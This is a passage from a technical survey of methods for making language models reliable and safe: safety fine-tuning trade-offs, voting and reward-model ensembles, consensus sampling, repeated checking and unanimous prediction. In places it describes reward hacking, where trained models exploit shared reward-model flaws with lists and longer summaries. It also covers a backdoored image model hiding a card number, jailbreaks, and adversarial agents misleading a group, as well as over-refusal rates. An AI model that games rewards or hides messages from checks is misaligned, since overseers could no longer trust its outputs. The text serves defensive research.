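Developers can also limit how far the parameters move in the first place. A layer of a network stores its parameters in a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is the rank of the update, and s is a scaling constant. In a 5,000 by 5,000 layer, for example, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 10,000.

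In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and stayed close to their original reasoning scores, and a LoRA rank of 1 was enough. Earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only one or a few directions in a model's internal activity. But when they fine-tuned all the parameters of the 14-billion-parameter model on the DirectRefusal dataset, the changes in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Much of that change may have been unnecessary for safety and harmful to reasoning.

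Their theory uses a simplified linear model to predict when LoRA should preserve the old skill. If the safety task needs rank r₀ and the developer chooses a larger rank r, the damage to the old skill is at most roughly proportional to (r − r₀)/m, where m measures how many independent directions the old skill uses. Reasoning presumably uses many, so it can tolerate a rank that is too high. Following simple instructions may use fewer, which could explain why LoRA failed to give a good trade-off on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. But that model was also smaller and from a different generation than the others, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

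Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety on plainly harmful questions but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The false refusals that Lee and colleagues found also came from LoRA training on DirectRefusal. The small update protected the model's reasoning but did not teach it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Training on the model's own outputs

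Safety examples usually come from people or from a different model. The model being trained has to change its style of reasoning as well as its decisions to fit them. Xie and colleagues tried to avoid the change in style by asking the model to restate each example in its own words. They kept the original example if the new version was too long or only commented on the task. They then fine-tuned the model as usual.

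With DirectRefusal, this raised s1.1-7B's average reasoning accuracy from 18.5% to 48.7%, still nine points below its original accuracy. With STAR-1, which had done less damage, the gain was only about three points. A 32-billion-parameter version lost about 8 points of reasoning accuracy instead of 21, but it handled 82% of jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 92% after training on the original examples.

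Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on rewritten examples with low-rank updates, and it reached 98.7% safety with no loss of reasoning. It isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed, because training apparently hardly took effect in the comparison run, which used low-rank updates with unmodified examples. All three safety scores that make up the average were unchanged after that run.

Lee and colleagues go further and have the model write its own safety examples. Their method, ThinkSafe, works as follows:

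1. Put an instruction in front of each harmful request that tells the model the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. Let the model reason and answer. Harmless requests go in without the instruction.
3. Discard every answer that a separate safety model judges unsafe.
4. Remove the instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining answers.

Lee and colleagues justify this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, let p be the original model's distribution over answers, let a be the probability that the safety model accepts one of them, and let p⁺ be the distribution of the accepted answers. Any set of training answers that contains only accepted ones, with distribution q, satisfies

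KL(q‖p) = −ln a + KL(q‖p⁺)

The first term is the unavoidable change from excluding unsafe answers. If the model answers safely 20% of the time, this term is about 1.6. The second term is zero only when the training answers follow the model's own distribution of safe answers. A teacher with a different style increases the second term, and the extra instruction also increases it somewhat, so ThinkSafe only approximates the minimum. Lee and colleagues add that a small divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model will perform.

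The results are good by the standards of this field. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, harmful responses fell from 53% to 29% on the HarmBench test set and from 36% to 10% on StrongREJECT. Average reasoning accuracy fell by half a point, and false refusals rose only from 1.2% to 2%. But a model that still responds harmfully to 29% of HarmBench requests is very far from reliable.

### Checkable rewards

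In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a final number or running code, so the model can't earn a reward merely by sounding right. This is easy in mathematics, but no program can determine whether a response is safe. Sun and colleagues call all their rewards verifiable, but they use GPT-4o to grade safety. It scores whether the model recognised the harmful intent, avoided harmful content, gave an answer consistent with its reasoning, and offered useful advice. Only the maths and code problems, which they mix in to preserve reasoning, have rewards that a program can check.

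They also remove conflicts between the gradients. When ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which subtracts the part that works against reasoning. As an invented example with two parameters, let g_r be (1, 0) and g_s be (−0.6, 0.8). The corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8), which no longer affects reasoning to a first approximation and keeps 80% of its original length. The protection covers only the skills in the reasoning examples. A translation skill that they don't exercise can still decline.

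In the seven-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%, while average ability fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. Average ability fell by three to four points under two standard reinforcement learning methods that rewarded the model for safety alone. Accuracy on one programming benchmark fell further than the average, from 39.8% to 33.7%. Without the gradient correction, the programming score would have been about one point lower still, and the score on a maths benchmark 2.5 points lower.

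The safety scores also come with a high rate of false refusals. They match the scores of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests across three test sets, while the original model refused 5%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests and rewarded the model for answering them, false refusals fell to 22%, and the safety score on two of the test sets fell from 99% to 96%.

Checkable rewards may help more at an earlier stage. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied the reverse problem of whether training in maths and code makes a model less safe. Supervised training on worked solutions raised the rate of harmful responses by 25 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards did not raise it overall. A developer who teaches reasoning with checkable rewards would have less safety to restore afterwards,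 and so less reason to give up capability. But results varied, and on the largest test set, harmful responses from their own 32-billion-parameter model rose from about 10% to 16%.

### When safety training makes a model more useful

Safety training doesn't always reduce usefulness. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's despite the benchmark losses, because a raw language model often continues a request instead of carrying it out. The benchmarks didn't measure most of what users gained. Much of that gain came from training the model to be helpful, so the result provides little evidence about training on refusals alone.

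Some benchmark scores also rise after safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their seven-billion-parameter model improved across the reasoning tasks after low-rank safety training. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports a method that cut unsafe answers from 53.4% to 1.0% while maintaining general reasoning. Scores on all four benchmarks rose after one component was added, which discourages mismatches between safe reasoning and unsafe answers.

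SafeChain had also reported gains on some reasoning benchmarks, which Huang and colleagues disputed. Both may have been right about their own tests, because whether safety training appears to help can depend on the benchmark. When Lee and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on the SafeChain dataset, its accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on school-level word problems but fell from 68% to 62% on competition maths.

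### What a benchmark drop can hide

A drop in score can overstate the capability lost if the test prevents the model from showing what it can do. Xie and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the reasoning and the answer together. A model that reaches the limit before answering gets no credit, even if it would have solved the problem. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on a broad knowledge benchmark, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. This suggests that some scores reflect the length or format of the answers as well as the model's ability.

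AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy. The fall from 40% to 13% in *Safety Tax* means that the model solved four problems instead of twelve. The decline is credible because scores on the other two benchmarks also fell, but a difference of one or two problems would mean very little. Huang and colleagues trained the model on safety examples alone, in what they describe as a simplified pipeline, so their figures are better read as the loss from careless safety training than as the smallest loss possible.

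Benchmarks may also underestimate the penalty. Most benchmarks consist of short questions with known answers, and few contain harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the lost usefulness may even count as safety. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful question asks for the "f word" in Spanish. A model that refuses gets a better safety score, although a language student might reasonably want to know.

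More importantly for reliability, these studies measure the capability lost in reaching a fairly modest level of safety. The 14-billion-parameter model from Sun and colleagues gave no harmful responses to the 313 plain requests in StrongREJECT. By the rule of three, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be almost 1%, about ten thousand times the one-in-a-million standard.

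## Buying reliability with several models that vote

A developer who can't make a single model reliable enough can run several models on the same input and combine their answers. This multiplies the cost of inference, so it is worth doing only if failures drop by much more than the cost rises.

### What a vote can achieve

Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two models are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. The sum is

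3e² − 2e³

When e is 1%, this comes to about 0.03%, so the developer pays for three answers and gets 34 times fewer errors. Seven models would reduce the error rate to about one in three million.

Real models also fail on some of the same inputs. Suppose a tenth of each model's 1% error comes from inputs on which every model fails, and the rest is independent.

| Members | Inference cost | Error if all failures are independent | Error if a tenth are shared |
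|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3× | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 5× | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 7× | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Three members still reduce errors eightfold, but adding more barely helps, and the error rate can't fall below 0.1%. To reach one in a million, shared failures would have to make up less than one in 10,000 of each member's failures. Showing this directly takes about three million trials without a joint failure, as many as a single model would need. Developers who use voting therefore still need the long test, unless they have another good reason to believe that the members fail independently.

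Errors can be correlated even when the members make their random choices separately, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, a hypothetical model that is wrong 60% of the time on one input in 60 and always right on the rest has an average error of 1%. If it answers three times and the majority wins, the vote is wrong 64.8% of the time on the hard inputs, and the overall error rises to 1.08%. With hundreds of votes, the overall error approaches 1.67%, because the majority is wrong on nearly every hard input.

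Weak members can also make a group less accurate than its best member. If a model with a 1% error rate votes with two others that are wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 1.18% of the time, even if the errors are independent. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, measured a much larger loss when they combined small language models by averaging their probabilities for each next token. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the best model alone got 72.1% right. With one method of combining them, the best two models got 67.5% right and the best three got 59.6%.

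Errors in matching the models' different vocabularies caused part of that loss, and a better matching method kept the three-model ensemble at 73.0%. Zeng and colleagues also gave less weight to tokens and models that disagreed with the rest. This raised the worst result from 59.6% to just under 73%, which is still less than one point better than the best model alone.

### How often models make the same mistake

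In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write many versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, although engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs.

Language models have more in common than those programs did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using several collections of results, the largest covering 349 models. This rate matters for a vote because two models that make different mistakes can't form a majority. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company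 Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, even though they have no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions.

Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often. Someone who picks the most accurate models for an ensemble may therefore also be picking the ones most likely to share mistakes.

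In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82, although the models came from three companies. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architectures caused this correlation.

These correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The error on a question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. Some answers may also have been in the training data. The cause of the correlation matters less to a developer who wants to average the forecasts, since averaging can't remove an error that the models share.

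### Abstaining when the members disagree

An ensemble can also decline to answer when its members disagree. If three independent models each have a 1% error rate and the system answers only when they are unanimous, it gives a wrong answer to at most one in a million questions and abstains on about 3%. But if the models share a flaw that makes them all give the same wrong answer on 0.1% of questions, the system's error rate rises to about 0.1%.

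In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use a less strict rule. They train several classifiers that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the parameters' random starting values. The ensemble gives the most common label only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. With ten members and a 5% risk of error, the vote must be at least 9 to 1. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten abstained on 1–5% of inputs in most cases, and ensembles trained with different random choices never contradicted each other when both gave an answer.

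The ensemble is guaranteed, with at least the chosen confidence, either to abstain or to give the label that most models trained this way would give. That label can still be wrong. If nearly all such models misread a certain kind of scan, the ensemble will too, and the lopsided vote will make its answer look dependable.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when an optimizer searches for them. In RLHF, the language model can learn to produce bad answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should make reward hacking harder, because several of them would have to overrate the same bad answer.

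Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping a user in conversation, and writing factually consistent summaries of news.

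On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But on the first two tasks, when two models built on different starting models each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. Reward models built on the same starting model were more alike and overrated one another's choices. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared ensembles of five reward models built on different starting models with ensembles of five built on the same starting model.

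For the Reddit summaries, a language model wrote up to 64 candidates and the largest reward models picked the best. An even larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary was better than one the language model wrote without this selection.

| Who picks the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five that share a starting model | 87.3% |
| Five with different starting models | 90.0% |

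The best ensemble reduced the share of summaries that didn't win from 14.7% to 10%, but it requires training five language models from scratch. Reward-model ensembles that take less compute usually share a starting model, so their members are less diverse. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may make some of the same mistakes. A different language model, not trained on that data, also rated ensembles above single reward models but detected more reward hacking.

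Reinforcement learning exposed errors that every member of the ensemble shared. In the conversation task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data contained lists. After training against the ensemble, the language model used lists in roughly half of its answers. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied more from the original posts. The model trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

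Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how far the language model moves from the reward models' training data. Near that data, the reward models give different scores when they are uncertain. Further away, they can all extend the same pattern (for example, that longer answers are better) and give a bad answer similarly high scores. This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial preference labels in the same year and found ensembles to be an effective remedy.

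### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on a task where most errors were random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make, on average, about a thousand errors, and one is enough to ruin the solution.

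The system asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for one move per call. Each call received the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the call for the following move. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes.

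Suppose each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the whole task of s steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power s. If calls are wrong once in a thousand times, a required lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the million moves without an error. A lead of three gives 99.9%. Even a trillion moves would require a lead of only five.

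The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of s, and the expected cost is about

c · s · k / (2p − 1)

where c is the cost of one call. Total cost therefore grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the length of the task. In this example, the system needs just over three calls per move.

The small steps are essential. If one call had to produce 1,000 moves and got each right 99% of the time, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely correct. A vote would hardly ever include two matching correct answers. In general, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

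Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Roughly 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, one or two such moves would have been expected in the whole run, but without the filter there were many more.

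The finished run used a lead of three and made no errors. By the statistical rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than about three moves in a million wrong on this task. Most moves needed three votes, but one needed 18. In the sample answers for that move, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed an illegal move. Two of these answers proposed the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as different answers. This split the vote for the wrong move and helped the right answer win.

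The task suited voting. Every move had one correct answer, so the system could compare answers exactly. The prompt gave the strategy, and each call otherwise needed only the last move and the current position. The moves were similarly difficult, and nobody was choosing positions to make the model fail. The researchers could also calculate the right answers in advance, which let them measure p before paying for the full run. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge.

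In a small experiment on multiplication that begins to relax one of these conditions, the models also voted on how to divide the problem into parts. The system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. It is still unclear whether most important tasks can be split into steps this small.

### Consensus sampling

Majority voting fails when there are many good answers. Three models asked for a letter of complaint will write three different letters, and all of them may be fine. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the question of whether the models gave the same answer with the question of whether they could easily have done so. Their method needs to generate answers from each model and to calculate the probability that each model would give to any answer. With k models, it works as follows:

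1. Pick a model at random and let it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability of that answer under all k models.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the answer is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Here s is the number of models that the developer assumes are safe, though nobody has to know which ones. With three models and s = 2, the method accepts an answer 94% of the time if the models give it probabilities of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. If one model gives it a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.00001, the method accepts it about once in 10,000 times.

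A model that hides something in its output, such as a secret message in an image or a security flaw in long code, gives that output a much higher probability than the other models do. The method could therefore catch failures that nobody can see in the output.

The guarantee is that

risk of the output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

where risk is the probability of an unsafe answer. The proof is short. The chance that one round produces and accepts a particular answer is the average of all k probabilities times the acceptance probability, which leaves the average of the s smallest. This can't be greater than the average over the s safest models. Adding up all unsafe answers and all R rounds gives the bound. It holds for any definition of unsafe, even one that nobody has written down.

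The bound protects the system against a few bad models. Unlike a majority vote, which can be more reliable than its members, it does not guarantee that the group will be safer than its safe members. If those members produce an unsafe answer one time in a million, ten rounds raise the guaranteed limit on the system's risk to ten in a million.

The method abstains less often when the safe models overlap more. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common. If two of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ over R rounds. Getting this probability below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. Most answers would need fewer rounds, but each round requires one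 model to write an answer and all three to score it.

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, but it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

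The test was easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave no probability to any picture except its own. The formula predicts that half of all rounds will end in acceptance here, so about 6% of prompts should still lead to abstention after four rounds. It was partly luck that none did. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

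The approach is much harder to use for long text. If two models overlapped by 99% at each word, and the differences multiplied, they would overlap by less than 1% over 500 words. Earlier experiments found little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. Kalai and colleagues expect the approach to work better for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. They also suggest having large models give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the final answer, which would keep the versions close to one another.

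The assumption that s models are safe must also hold for the input in question. This is plausible for a backdoor, because an attacker would have to plant the hidden trigger in several separately trained models. It is less plausible for jailbreaks, since some work on many models at once. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that identifies models that appear unsafe on a task and excludes them from the group's decision, but it also assumes that the group starts with more safe models than unsafe ones.

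### Checking an answer repeatedly

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, so the members of an ensemble can vote on one answer instead of each writing their own. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, call this "repeated checking with regeneration". One model writes an answer, and n copies of a checking model independently approve or reject it. If at least k approve, the system releases the answer. Otherwise, the first model writes a new one. This resembles Redwood's injury filter but uses several votes instead of one classifier's score.

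Let b be the share of answers that are bad before checking. Let P_b be the probability that a bad answer gets at least k approvals, and P_g the same probability for a good one. The failure rate after checking is

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g)

The average cost, in multiples of the cost of writing one answer, is

(1 + n·r) / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g)

where r is the cost of one check relative to one answer. The numerator is the cost of an attempt, and the denominator is the chance that the attempt gets through.

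Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks with six checkers. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer 62% of the time without checking and 15.6% of the time with it, at 6.6 times the cost. The system wrote 2,405 answers to get 1,000 approvals, a rejection rate of 58%. In the second task, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from an attacker. It leaked information in 22% of a first sample of 50 answers without checking, and 3.2% of the time with it. The checkers rejected 137 answers, or 12%, and one of those rejections was a mistake.

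In the second improvement, checking reduced failures nearly fivefold rather than sevenfold, because only about 15% of the bot's answers, counting both rejected and released ones, were bad during the main test. By the formula above, checking also cost about 11 times as much as a single answer, because a check was more expensive than an answer in that task.

Watts and Sokol state that four of the six checkers had to approve, but their formulas give the predictions they report only if three approvals were enough. For the maths task, the same formulas predict that requiring four approvals would have reduced failures to about 4%, at nearly nine times the cost.

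Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as the developer spends more, if the answer most likely to win a checker's approval is safe. From their samples, they estimate that each tenfold reduction would cost another 10 to 13 times the price of one answer. They also estimate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 109 times the original cost in the first task and 160 times in the second.

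I wouldn't rely on the trillion figure. The more checkers there are, the more the system favours the answers they approve most often. There may be a bad answer that checkers approve more often than any good one. If the model writes that answer once in a million times, a sample of 50 or 100 answers is very unlikely to contain it. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the condition when there are so many possible answers, and they advise developers to run their own tests before any high-stakes use.

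The method as described never abstains. If the model can't produce an acceptable answer to some question, it will keep generating answers until a bad one is accepted, so a real system would need a limit on attempts and a safe default.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano faced a version of this problem in October 2016, a few months before his essay on consensus. He wanted to combine many calls to a weak agent into a slower but more capable system, a process he called capability amplification. Errors build up over many calls, so the combined system would fail more often than the weak agent, and repeated rounds would make failure almost certain. Reliability amplification is meant to lower the risk of failure again between rounds.

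He describes an unreliable agent as a mixture. With probability 1 − ε it is well-meaning, and with probability ε it is an adversary. For a single decision, the scheme is as follows:

1. Draw three agents from this mixture.
2. Let them talk for a while, and have each propose an action.
3. Have each agent vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approval.

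Two or more of the agents are adversaries with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, the same expression as for a majority vote. Christiano accepts failure in that case, since it is rare. The more common problem is a single adversary among the three, which has a probability of about 3ε. If the two good agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones and the group picks at random, it chooses the adversary's proposal a third of the time. The overall failure rate is then about ε, the same as for a single agent.

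The good agents therefore have to recognise good proposals better than chance. A failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.3% if a lone adversary wins only a tenth of the time, and to 0.03% if a lone adversary never wins.

Agents can recognise good proposals by consensus only if they are able to agree. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where an agent picks one of the 100 at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on any of them, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

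Voting is harder when agents must make a series of decisions. Each agent may have its own plan, and its first action may make sense only as part of that plan. If the group chooses that action, it then depends on that agent, and the others can't continue the plan if the agent later fails. The agents need a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

The agents must also have similar abilities. A much more intelligent adversary might persuade the other two, or tip the choice between their proposals towards one with a flaw they can't see. The chance that at least one of the three agents is an adversary is about 3ε, so a group that one adversary can mislead could be up to three times as likely to fail as a single agent.

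Three agents cost more to run than one, and as a group they can also be less capable. If they have a fixed period for a decision, they must spend some of it arguing and criticising proposals, while a single agent can spend all of it thinking about the problem.

Christiano's question was whether alternating the two kinds of amplification could still improve both capability and reliability. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds Δ′ units of capability and multiplies the failure rate by R′. A round of reliability amplification costs Δ units of capability and divides the failure rate by R. (This R has nothing to do with the number of rounds in consensus sampling.) His condition is

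Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

To see why, suppose there are m reliability rounds for every capability round. Capability grows overall if mΔ is less than Δ′, and the failure rate falls if m log R is greater than log R′. Some m satisfies both exactly when the condition holds.

In an invented example, capability amplification adds three units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while reliability amplification removes one unit and makes failures a quarter as common. With two reliability rounds for each capability round, the system gains one unit, and its failure rate falls by a factor of 1.6. If reliability amplification removed two units instead, no ratio of reliability rounds to capability rounds would improve both capability and reliability. Two reliability rounds would remove more capability than the system gained, while one would leave it less reliable than before.

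The condition is much easier to meet if good agents can always reach the right consensus, because a vote then makes the new failure rate roughly proportional to the square of the old one. If the failure rate rises tenfold, from ε to 10ε, a vote brings it to about 300ε², which is less than ε if ε is below one in 300. The rarer failures are to begin with, the more capability rounds the system can run between votes. Christiano thought the general condition was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". In the full scheme, a fast model would also learn to imitate the group between rounds, and any errors in that training would limit how reliable the system could become.

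In the mixture, whether an agent is good or bad is also assumed to be random, regardless of the input. If a question makes most copies of the agent bad, as a widely effective jailbreak might, voting makes failure on that question more likely. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

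## Exact agreement without running every model

Voting requires a separate call for every vote, and it can't remove errors that all the members share. An ensemble avoids both problems if it contains every model that fits the training data, the correct one is among them, and a short calculation can find what they all agree on. Such a calculation exists for some simple families of models.

### The unanimity principle

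Khani, Rinard and Liang worked out one such case in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016). Their program translates questions about geography into database queries, which consist of symbols called predicates. It learns from examples like these:

| Training question | Predicates |
|---|---|
| area of Iowa | area, IA |
| cities in Ohio | city, OH |
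| cities in Iowa | city, IA |

The training examples don't show which word produces which predicate. Khani and colleagues assume that each word always produces the same predicates, and that the output for a question is the sum of what its words produce. A model is a table of how many times each word produces each predicate, and it is consistent if it gives the right output for every training question. Under the unanimity principle, the program answers a new question only if all consistent models give the same output, and otherwise outputs "don't know".

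No training question asks for the area of Ohio, but the program can build that question from the three it has seen:

area of Iowa + cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa = area of Ohio

"Iowa", "cities" and "in" cancel out. The same sum on the output side gives {area, IA} + {city, OH} − {city, IA} = {area, OH}, so every consistent model gives this answer. The models can still differ on single words. In one model, "cities" produces the predicate city and "in" produces nothing, while in another, "in" produces city and "cities" produces nothing. The program must abstain on "population of Ohio" because "population" appears in no training question, so consistent models can map it to any meaning.

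In matrix form, let each row of S hold the word counts of one training question, let the same row of T hold its predicate counts, and let M be the model's table. The consistent models are the solutions of SM = T. If a new question x is a linear combination of training questions, x = aS for some list of coefficients a, then

xM = aSM = aT

for every consistent M. If x is not such a combination, some consistent models disagree about it. In the example, M has 24 unknown entries (six words times four predicates) and the training questions supply 12 equations. Twelve entries therefore remain free, and the consistent models form an infinite family.

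That count includes models with fractional and negative entries, which make no sense as word meanings. With non-negative whole numbers, only four models fit the three examples. All four translate the single word "Ohio" as OH, whereas models in the infinite family translate it differently from one another. Enlarging the family can therefore make the program abstain more often, but it can't introduce a wrong answer. The whole-number version takes more computation because the program has to solve two integer optimisation problems for each new question, which can be very slow.

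For the larger family, the program needs to check only two models. It picks one consistent model, then finds the second by moving a random distance in a random direction, staying among the consistent models. If the family disagrees about a question, the models that give the same answer as the first form a thin slice of the family, like a plane in a room. The second model has probability zero of landing on that slice, so if the two models agree, the whole infinite family does too (leaving aside rounding errors). The random choice matters because two models trained in the usual way might share a mistake.

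Every answer the program gives is guaranteed to be correct if the true model belongs to the family and the training outputs are right. The proof is Christiano's argument for consensus, with the true model as the good candidate. The guarantee holds even when later questions don't resemble the training questions. An attacker who chooses the questions can make the program abstain more often, but can't make it give a wrong answer. No other rule with this guarantee could answer more questions, because whenever two models that fit the training data disagree, either could be the true one.

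Khani and colleagues tested the linear version on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program recovered the predicates for 70% of the test questions. In 84% of those cases, the predicates could be combined into a full query in only one way. The program therefore produced full queries for 59% of the test questions, and all of those queries were correct. The best conventional program at the time got about 91% right but came with no guarantee.

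The proof's assumptions do not strictly hold for real questions, so the proof does not guarantee the perfect score seen in the test. The program produced about 165 full queries, so by the rule of three, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 1.8%.

### How often a perfect classifier must abstain

El-Yaniv and Wiener had studied the same principle for classifiers in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). Their classifier gives a label only if every candidate that fits the training data gives that label. They proved that no rule with guaranteed zero error has greater coverage, which is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. With N candidates and m training examples, coverage is at least

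1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ, for new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples. (If there are fewer possible inputs than candidates, N can be the number of inputs.)

With 1,000 candidates, 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the classifier answers at least 99.3% of inputs. With a million candidates, the same formula guarantees no coverage. An ordinary classifier that fits the same 100,000 examples and always answers would still have an error rate below 0.02%, because its error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. To guarantee zero errors, the amount of data must grow with the number of candidates itself. El-Yaniv and Wiener also showed that, in the worst case, no zero-error rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

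Infinite families can be worse. Suppose the candidates are straight lines that separate two classes of points, and the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. The lines all agree only inside the polygons formed by the training points of each class. A polygon with its corners on an arc touches the arc only at those corners, so a new point on the arc almost certainly falls outside it and the classifier abstains, however much training data it has. On less awkward distributions, including mixtures of bell curves, abstention shrinks towards zero as the training data grows, although the proven rate of decrease slows quickly as the number of dimensions rises.

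El-Yaniv and Wiener's classifier checks whether infinitely many lines agree on a new point without running each one. It adds the point to the training set with one label and tests whether a line can still separate the classes, then repeats the test with the other label. If a line can separate the classes in both cases, the classifier abstains.

### An infinite ensemble in one formula

Bayesian linear regression replaces strict agreement with a measure of disagreement. Its members are all the possible lists of weights w in the equation y = wᵀx + noise, and each member counts more if it fits the data better. Let the noise have variance σ², let each weight have variance τ² before training, and let the rows of X be the training inputs. The variance of a new prediction is

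σ² + xᵀ (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ x

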